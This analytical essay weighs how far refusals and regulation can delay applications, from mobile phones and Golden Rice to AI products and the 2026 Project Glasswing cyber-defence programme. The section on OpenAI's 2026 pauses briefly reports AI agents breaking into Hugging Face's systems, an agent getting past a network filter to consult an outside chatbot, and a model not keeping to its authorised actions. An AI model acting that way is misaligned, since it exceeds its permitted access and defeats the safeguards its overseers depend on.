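Suppose three companies will have the same application ready in months 0, 2 and 4. If a court stops the first company, the application arrives in month 2. If the court stops the first two, it arrives in month 4. Stopping only the second and third doesn't delay the application, because the first company still launches in month 0.

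It matters little how harshly the court treats a single company. Let t₁ and t₂ be the months when the first two suppliers are ready. If a restriction slows the first by x months, the application is late by

min(x, t₂ − t₁).

In the example, a one-month restriction delays the application by one month, but a ten-year ban delays it by only two months. The delay has no such limit when a rule binds every supplier. If a regulator refuses every company until month 84, the application is seven years late, however many companies are ready.

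The answer is similar when nobody knows who will be ready first and we use arrival rates instead. If ten companies each have an arrival rate of 0.5 a year, the average wait for the first arrival is about 2.4 months. It rises to 4.8 months if five give up, and to two years if nine do. Most of the delay therefore comes from stopping the last few companies, and the last one has the strongest reason to refuse because it would have the market to itself. Even if each of the ten has a 90 per cent chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that they all comply is only 35 per cent.

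This is roughly why Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that delaying a harmful application will more often require consensus than speeding up a useful one. One breakthrough by anyone is enough to make the application possible, and where success pays well, new developers and investors may replace those who drop out. Delay also creates opposition among people who want the technology and would be harmed if it came late, whereas nearly everyone can support a beneficial tool. In its appendices to their paper, Forethought acknowledges that the greater need for consensus may seem surprising, since the world can slow something down by doing nothing.

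The argument is strong when success pays well and anyone may launch without permission. If a supplier needs permission, a single refusal can prevent the launch. If success pays little, there may be no second supplier, so a pundit who threatened to sue the only charity building the track-record tool might delay it for years.

### Mobile phones in the United States

Mobile networks need radio spectrum, and in the United States the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides who may use it. Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, argues that cellular technology was ready for use in the early 1970s. The first US service started in Chicago in late 1983. Hausman blames the FCC's indecision for a delay of seven to ten years.

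AT&T, which had invented the technology, wanted to be the only operator in each city, arguing that a single network would use the spectrum most efficiently. Its potential competitors wanted the FCC to exclude AT&T because mobile phones might compete with its landlines. In the early 1980s the FCC settled on two operators per area. It then planned hearings to choose among the applicants, which risked getting stuck in legal disputes. It later used lotteries in smaller markets.

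Hausman estimated the cost of the delay by first working out how demand depended on price, using data from the 30 largest metropolitan areas from 1989 to 1993. He then calculated how much more customers would have been willing to pay than they did. By 1994 this surplus was $31 billion to $50 billion a year. For 1983, he assumed that the service had already existed for ten years and cost 50 per cent more than in 1994. On that assumption, consumers lost $33.5 billion that year, in 1994 dollars, or $16.7 billion if demand was also half as strong. He puts the total loss at close to $100 billion.

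Two economists criticised the estimates in comments published with the paper. Ariel Pakes pointed out that the estimates depend on what people would pay at prices nobody had ever charged. He trusted Hausman's simpler lower estimate more than the full statistical model, but still thought the losses were staggering. Gregory Rosston, who worked for the FCC, objected to the scenario Hausman used for an earlier launch. A handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991, so the price of an earlier service could have been far more than 50 per cent higher. The FCC's plans of 1974 and 1975 would also have given the spectrum to a single operator, so Americans might have got mobile phones sooner but from a monopoly.

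The length of the delay is uncertain too. Hausman notes that Japan and Scandinavia had mobile service while Americans waited, but Japan's first network opened in 1979 and the Nordic countries' in 1981. By that comparison the United States was only two to four years late. The longer figure is right only if the technology was good enough for paying customers in the early 1970s, when microprocessors had just come on the market.

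Voicemail is a clearer example of a case where no other supplier stepped in. In 1981 AT&T asked to offer it through its local telephone exchanges. The FCC feared that telephone customers would end up subsidising the service, and refused unless AT&T kept it separate from the local network. The court order that broke up AT&T then barred its former local companies from offering voicemail at all. The FCC expected other firms to serve households and small businesses, but according to Hausman they never did. The local companies introduced the service in 1990, after the court and the FCC relented, and had 16 million customers by 1996. Hausman estimates the delay at five to seven years.

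Nobody else stepped in, probably because the cheapest way to provide voicemail was through exchanges that only the local telephone companies controlled. Customers could buy an answering machine instead. Rosston suggested that the FCC may have withheld permission as a bargaining tool to make the telephone companies open their networks to competitors. If so, the FCC chose to accept part of the delay in pursuit of that goal.

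Nobody at the time knew how much delaying mobile phones would cost. AT&T once predicted about a million American subscribers by 1999, but there were already 42 million by the end of 1996.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is a genetically engineered rice that contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Scientists had a prototype in 1999. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, report that experts expected the first commercial varieties by 2002. They calculate that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life by going ten years without the rice.

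They also ask how large the Indian government must have thought the risks were, if it was acting rationally. In their model, the government can approve the rice now or wait to learn whether its fears are justified. Let N be the value of introducing the rice if the fears are groundless, q the chance that they are, h the yearly rate at which decisive information arrives, and μ the discount rate. Waiting makes sense if the feared cost is at least

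N × (μ + (1 − q)h) / (μ + h).

Wesseler and Zilberman set N at $2.76 billion, q at 50 per cent, h at 10 per cent and μ at about 3 per cent. The feared cost must then be at least $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year over ten years. With more optimistic figures for the health benefits, this minimum rises to $11.6 billion.

This amount is only the smallest fear that would explain the rice's delay if the government reasoned as the model assumes. The paper treats it as an indicator of the opponents' power, but it doesn't measure anyone's influence. If the rice was late for some other reason, the calculation provides no information about the opposition.

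The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover found little evidence that activists were to blame for Golden Rice's delay, although activists destroyed one test plot in 2013. They think the delay came from problems with the rice itself. In Genetic Literacy Project's *Anti-GMO activists can't be blamed for Golden Rice's unfulfilled promise* (2016), Stone says the rice had not succeeded in test plots in the Philippines, where the leading research was under way. According to WashU's *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*, breeders were still struggling to produce strains that yielded as well as ordinary rice.

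Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that regulation had slowed the breeding. Regulators approve each insertion of the new genes separately, so breeders had to cross a single engineered plant into each local variety instead of trying many insertions in parallel. They also answered critics who said that other remedies for vitamin A deficiency existed, arguing that these were likely to be expensive and that the deficiency persisted in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

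The reply makes it plausible that rules caused much of the delay, but it also implies that Indian farmers had no finished variety to plant in 2002. The first prototype contained little beta-carotene, and scientists didn't report a version with about 20 times as much until 2005. So the 1.4 million years are better understood as the loss from not having the rice than as the loss from a refusal to approve it.

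The Philippines permitted commercial growing in July 2021, but the Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024, according to PhilRice, the government institute that developed the local version. PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported that the court was still reviewing the case in December 2025.

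Golden Rice was easier to block because there was little profit in it. Its developers give the technology away, and Stone pointed out in WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020) that the rice still needed a company to grow seed in marketable quantities. Genetically engineered cotton faced similar opposition in India, but it made money for farmers and seed companies. Farmers in Gujarat were already growing an unapproved version in 2001, and the government approved the crop the following year.

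### Which AI applications are exposed

Voicemail, mobile phones and Golden Rice had different obstacles, and AI applications can face any of them.

| Obstacle | Past example | AI application that could face it | What could end the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party controls a scarce input | Telephone exchanges, radio spectrum | A diagnostic tool that needs one health service's records | Another source of data, or a law that opens access |
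| Every supplier needs approval | Golden Rice, mobile phones | Software that treats patients without a doctor | Approval, or a launch in another country |
| Few suppliers and weak profit | Golden Rice | The track-record tool for pundits | A charity, a government or a hobbyist |

Obstacles last longer when an application faces several at once. A required approval is less of a barrier when many rich companies are lobbying to get it, and low profits matter less when a hobbyist can launch the application without permission. Most office software faces none of these obstacles, because dozens of firms can build it on rented models and sell it the same day.

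AI developers are less able to hold back an application by restricting their models than when OpenAI restricted chatbots built on GPT-3, because downloadable models now catch up with the best closed ones within about a year.

### Italy and the European Union

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against ChatGPT. It said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, and that ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their personal data.

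Italy's block on ChatGPT lasted four weeks, but many Italians probably went without such a tool for less time than that. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied programmers on GitHub and found that the output of Italian users fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Italians also used more tools that hide a user's location. The block didn't cover Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model.

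Companies have also launched several AI products later in the European Union than elsewhere.

| Product | First launch elsewhere | Launch in the EU | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |

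Regulation explains some of these lags. Google postponed Bard after the Irish data protection authority said it had not received enough information, and the same authority objected to Meta training on users' posts. Apple blamed its delay on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. The law covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, so Apple offered the same features in English on Macs in the EU from the start. Companies may also have launched elsewhere first for other reasons, such as translation. These are prominent cases, so they overstate the typical delay. ChatGPT, for example, was available in the EU on the day it launched.

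A product can also arrive late without delaying the application. Germans who couldn't use Bard in May 2023 could still use ChatGPT, so they had a chat assistant, though Bard's delay deprived them of a particular brand and perhaps of lower prices or better quality. Europeans would go without the application only if every adequate supplier stayed out of their market.

A ban in one country usually doesn't delay the application elsewhere. It can if that country has the only capable supplier, if its market is so large that companies won't build the product without access to it, or if other governments copy the ban, as several European authorities considered doing after Italy's order.

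Blocking an AI product may not stop people from using the model behind it. In January 2025 the Italian authority acted against the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek. But DeepSeek had already published the model for anyone to download, so an Italian company could still run it on its own computers.

### The pauses at OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) explained that the company had also kept on hold until 28 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Six days after that date, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers, so the pause probably delayed the launch by weeks at most.

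A second pause followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), an agent in training had got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI announced that it would stop other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools. It said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

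Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Other companies kept launching models. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first with restricted access. Outsiders can't tell whether either model matches GPT-6.1 Astra. But an application that needed a model slightly better than GPT-6 Astra would only have to wait until any company, not just OpenAI, offered one.

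If all suppliers hold back over the same worry, the gaps between them no longer limit the delay. In the earlier example, the application arrives in month 6 if all three companies pause for six months. There were signs of this in 2026, when Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns. That July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found the request vague enough to cover many different policies.

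A company that shelves a release holds back a product but keeps the capability. This can widen the gap between its internal models and those available to the public, and Fist and colleagues warn that power could become concentrated if that gap grows large. A pause in training delays the capability itself, which also delays the viability date of every application that depends on it.

A pause in training doesn't delay applications that existing models can already support, and it may bring them forward. Under a proposal by Fist and colleagues, companies would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work if automated AI research crossed a threshold of severe risk. They could run existing models for more people, develop new applications, or make further automation safer. Capabilities might then improve more slowly than they otherwise would, and launch lags might shorten.

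### When a delay could last for decades

Golden Rice comes close to being an example of a decades-long delay. Philippine courts were still blocking it 26 years after the first prototype, although breeding took up part of that time. An AI application could be delayed as long if every important country required approval, its makers earned little, and its opponents could keep officials in doubt. An AI-designed treatment that nobody can patent might meet all three conditions. Such a delay is much harder to imagine for software that runs on a downloadable model, because one programmer in one country could release it to everyone.

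An international limit on the computing power used to train AI models could delay many applications at once by holding back their viability dates. The length of the delay would depend on how quickly researchers learned to do more with the computing power they had. Suppose the limit stays at today's level, and a capability would need K times as much with today's methods. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, the capability arrives after

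ln K / ln g years.

Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3 implied a g of about 2.8. If K is 1,000, the wait is 6.7 years. Without the limit, if the computing power used in training also grew fourfold a year, the wait would be 2.9 years, so the limit delays the capability by just under four years. But researchers need computing power for their experiments, so a strict limit would probably also slow their progress. If g fell to 1.3, the wait would be 26 years and the delay about 23. A fixed limit on large training runs is therefore unlikely to hold a capability back for decades by itself. Governments would have to restrict research as well, or keep lowering the limit.

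The best argument that governments could enforce such a limit is that AI needs advanced chips, which are scarce. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most leading AI chips. The largest data centres are also hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city. The slow spread of nuclear weapons is somewhat encouraging. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. International inspections and control of nuclear material helped, but so did alliances that reduced countries' need for their own weapons.

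Inspecting AI is harder in some ways, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. Fist and colleagues recommend that the United States develop prototypes of verification technology, build a fully verifiable data centre and find ways to monitor other countries' computing power without those countries' help. The need for this work suggests that inspectors couldn't yet confidently enforce a strict agreement. Without good verification, a country can sign and cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a vast secret programme to make them.

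The gains from cheating would also grow over time. As methods improved, a smaller and less visible data centre would be enough to break the limit. Governments would have to keep enforcing the limit through changes of leadership while giving up some economic growth and medical progress, which Fist and colleagues list among the possible downsides of a slowdown.

Political support for binding limits was weak in early October 2026. The accord that six American technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September was voluntary, and President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. The United States and China had agreed to talks on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November, but had not agreed to limit computing power. A limit that lasted a few years, perhaps after a serious accident, is easier to imagine than one that lasted for decades. Even under such a limit, people could keep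 using the models they had already downloaded and build any application those models support.

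## What a shift of months is worth while AI improves quickly

If nobody can bring most applications forward by decades, the case for speeding them up depends on what months are worth. An earlier launch may let people enjoy a benefit sooner. It may also make a protective tool available before the danger it is meant to counter. The second kind of value depends far more than the first on how fast AI is improving.

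### Benefits enjoyed sooner

The gain from getting a benefit sooner is the yearly benefit multiplied by the number of years it is brought forward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outbreak-monitoring tool prevents 2,000 deaths a year once hospitals widely use it. Bringing it forward by six months prevents another 1,000 deaths. This holds even if hospitals adopt the tool slowly, as long as every stage of adoption also moves forward by six months.

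The gain is smaller if only the launch moves. Suppose use grows in a straight line from launch to full use three years later. If the tool launches six months earlier but hospitals still reach full use on the original date, the extra use is worth three months of the full benefit, or 500 deaths prevented.

Rapid progress doesn't necessarily reduce this kind of gain. If a much better product will replace the tool on a fixed date, launching the tool six months earlier gives it six more months of useful life. But if the replacement comes before many hospitals have adopted the tool, launching earlier adds little benefit.

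### How much AI improves in six months

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out that months matter more when AI improves quickly, and measurements of AI's progress can roughly quantify this. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months. With a doubling time of four months, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 in six months.

The best-known measurements come from METR, a research non-profit that times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is how long those people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimates that horizons have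 doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 109 days on METR's previous set of tasks.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes similar estimates for cybersecurity tasks but requires 80 per cent success. It also worked out a doubling time from METR's data at that level of success, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in six months |
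|---|---|---|
| METR, software tasks, new task set | 89 days | 4.1-fold |
| METR, software tasks, previous task set | 109 days | 3.2-fold |
| AISI, from METR's data at 80% success | 4.2 months | 2.7-fold |
| AISI, cybersecurity tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.4-fold |
| AISI, cybersecurity tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.7-fold |

None of these figures is precise. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set. AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and for most tasks it relied on experts' guesses about how long the work would take. Two models from spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than AISI's trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

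The tasks also differ from most work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are self-contained and well specified, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could finish in two hours without knowing the project. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the headline figure covers only software and that succeeding half the time is a low standard.

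Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmarks with data on real work inside AI companies. He finds that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustment for flawed tasks and tools. Estimates based on the benchmarks are 33 to 41 times longer. A constant gap would not change the value of six months, because the earlier and later task lengths would shrink by the same factor. Slower growth would reduce it, and Naam also finds that task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied. If the length of real tasks doubled only once a year, it would grow by a factor of 1.4 in six months.

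Some evidence also suggests that each month has become more valuable. METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

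An application is not necessarily 2.8 times as useful when its AI can complete tasks 2.8 times as long. The increase may add nothing to a task that AI already did well, but even a small improvement can make a big difference to a task that was just out of reach. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 security flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in a version two releases earlier. The models were only about two months apart, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

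### Arriving before the threat

The chance that a small shift in timing puts a defence ahead of the danger it counters depends on how close together the two are expected to arrive and how uncertain those dates are.

Suppose a defence arrives on average μ months after the matching threat, and the gap varies around that average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ months. The chance that the defence comes first is

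Φ(−μ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ is 3 and σ is 6, the defence comes first 31 per cent of the time. Bringing it forward by three months raises the chance to 50 per cent. The table shows what the same three months achieve in other cases, all invented.

| Average position of the defence | Standard deviation | Chance of coming first | Chance after a three-month shift | Gain |
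|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months late | 6 months | 31% | 50% | 19 points |
| 3 months late | 24 months | 45% | 50% | 5 points |
| 12 months late | 6 months | 2% | 7% | 4 points |
| 6 months early | 6 months | 84% | 93% | 9 points |

Moving a defence three months earlier puts it ahead of a threat only if the threat arrives between the defence's new date and its old one. The threat is unlikely to fall in those three months when its timing is very uncertain. A defence that is a year behind the threat will rarely get ahead of it by arriving three months sooner.

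Faster progress makes close races more common. Suppose a defence would be six months late on average, with a standard deviation of 12 months. Bringing it forward by three months raises its chance of coming first from 31 to 40 per cent. If all of AI develops twice as fast, the average gap and the standard deviation both halve, and the same three months raise the chance from 31 to 50 per cent. However, a faster market may also leave fewer months to gain.

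The calculation treats a late defence as a total failure, which suits a threat that does all its damage at once. Many threats do more damage the longer people go without protection. For these threats, we should count the expected months of exposure, with zero months if the defence arrives before the threat. If the defence is three months late on average, bringing it forward three months removes 1.8 months of expected exposure when the standard deviation is 6 months, and 1.6 months when it is 24. So uncertainty about timing greatly weakens the case for preparing against a single catastrophe, but hardly affects the case for preparing against continuing harm such as online fraud.

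### Early access for cyber defenders

In 2026, software security provided a real test of what a few months are worth. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview could find serious software flaws and work out how to exploit them without human help. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. On 7 April, the company began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

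About 50 organisations took part in Project Glasswing at first. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

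One rival had largely caught up with Mythos Preview in about three weeks. On 30 April, Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview at finding security flaws, and that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. But a newer version of Mythos Preview did better in AISI's simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3.

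Attackers who needed a model without safeguards had to wait longer. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Counting from 7 April, a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November at that lag, though AISI cautioned that downloadable models might not repeat the spring's large jump on the same schedule.

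AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, shortly before its planned release for download. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable models completed it in six or seven. On a separate test of 41 known flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting these tasks.

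The length of the head start therefore depends on what it is measured against. If GPT-5.5 would have served a software company equally well, early access may have given the company only about three weeks more than it would have had on the default path. The head start over attackers who relied on downloadable models was at least three and a half months.

Defenders' progress in that time depended mainly on who had to make the repairs. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Companies could fix their own code quickly, as Mozilla did. Repairs were much slower in *open-source* software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of such software, who had fixed 75. Some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

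The backlog then grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by 2 November Anthropic's public record included 37,966 possible flaws, of which 217, or about 0.6 per cent, were marked as fixed. Only 15 of those fixes had been added since early September. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of the reports he received and concluded that 19 did not describe security flaws.

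VulnCheck, a security company, calls this a failure, but the record understates the repairs. It appears to cover only Anthropic's scans of open-source software, not what partners fixed in their own products. VulnCheck found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the number the record marks as fixed. Many of the 37,966 findings are also unchecked, so some will turn out to be harmless or nonexistent.

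The rise in findings that Anthropic marked as duplicates, from 2 to 1,670 in two months, is more telling. VulnCheck attributes it to reports waiting for months while somebody else finds and fixes the flaw. If that is right, early access did not make those repairs happen any sooner.

VulnCheck also knew of only 2 of the 442 flaws being used in attacks, and suggests that the danger was exaggerated. It may have been, but a successful head start would also leave attackers with few flaws to use. We can't tell these explanations apart without knowing what attackers would have done on the default path.

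For volunteer-run software, checking reports and writing repairs had become slower than finding flaws, so a charity could probably have gained more time by paying people to do that work. Anthropic partly addressed this by supporting a programme that helps maintainers handle reports. In October it also launched a tool that lets maintainers request scans, but Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that they still have to check the results themselves.

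### When the gain fades or backfires

An application's lead may disappear before it matters, because the market catches up or a new model makes the work obsolete. But even a short lead can have lasting results. Mythos Preview led its closest rival for only weeks, but the repairs Mozilla made to flaws in that time have lasted.

A more serious worry is that the same tool may help attackers. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, said that such a model could be "a meaningful accelerant for attackers" if released carelessly, according to The News International's *Project Glasswing explained*. In the ordering model, the defence's chance of coming first depends on how far the work moves the defence compared with the threat. In the example where that chance is 31 per cent, a project that brought the defence forward by three months but the threat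 forward by four would leave the defence four months late on average and reduce the chance to 25 per cent.

This is a good reason to choose work that helps defenders more than attackers, such as repairing software or helping people install updates. Restricting access can help too, though only until someone else releases a similar model. Refusing to build defensive tools wouldn't stop attackers' tools from improving. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that AI's ability to attack computer systems increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements. Other kinds of tool need different precautions. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that coordination tools could help a small group seize power, and that tools for making binding commitments could help people extort others.

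Work on useful applications might also speed up AI progress overall and bring every AI-related danger closer. Forethought thinks this effect is very small for applications such as negotiation tools, which contribute little to AI research. They might attract investment to AI, but they might also draw talented people away from building more powerful models. The effect could be substantial for tools that automate research, including AI safety research, because the same methods may help people develop AI faster. For such tools, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having them sooner against the chance to prepare better if AI progressed more slowly.

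METR's study of Anthropic attributed about 80 per cent of the company's acceleration to the use of AI in its own research, though with great uncertainty. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. If METR is closer to the truth, funding an AI research assistant would probably speed up AI development, even if the assistant is meant for safety researchers.

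If AI as a whole arrives a month sooner, defences that consist of AI software may also arrive about a month sooner, but laws, clinical trials and volunteers' repairs mostly won't. The threats would also arrive a month sooner, leaving a month less to prepare those slower defences.

### Ord on advancing progress

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines a graph of humanity's quality of life over time and shifts the whole curve one year earlier, to represent all progress arriving a year sooner. Because quality of life has generally been rising, the new curve is higher at almost every date. The value of the shift is the area between the two curves up to humanity's end.

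Whether that value is positive depends on what ends human history. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year of life today is worth 100 units and the last year of human history will be worth 200. If an asteroid will end that history on a fixed date, the shift gains 100 units by replacing a year worth 100 with one worth 200. But if humanity will die out soon after inventing a terrible weapon, faster progress also brings the weapon forward by a year, so people lose the year worth 100 without gaining another.

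Ord argues that historical evidence of rising living standards can't settle whether advancing progress is good, because it doesn't show whether progress will also bring forward humanity's end. He doesn't claim that advancing progress is bad. He treats speeding up some kinds of progress relative to others as a different intervention, which could make humanity's future longer or better.

The same distinction applies to AI applications. If every threat and every defence came three months sooner, their order would not change, so there would be no gain in the ordering example. Earlier access to a medicine would still save lives in those three months, but only moving some applications relative to others could prevent a catastrophe by changing the order.

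Ord also concludes that if advancing all progress would be bad but advancing some parts would be good, then advancing the remaining parts is probably even worse. He suggests that moral and institutional progress may be the parts to speed up, and that delaying technological progress might even be right. A negotiation tool for governments is a new technology meant to improve institutions, so it could belong with the parts to speed up or the parts to delay.

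*Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* directs readers to one reply by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who argue that faster progress can lower the total risk of catastrophe because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage of technology and richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. Their argument is strongest when each year at a given stage carries its own risk, as in a long nuclear stand-off. It is weaker when the danger comes from the invention itself and people need a certain amount of time to prepare, as volunteer maintainers of open-source software did in 2026.
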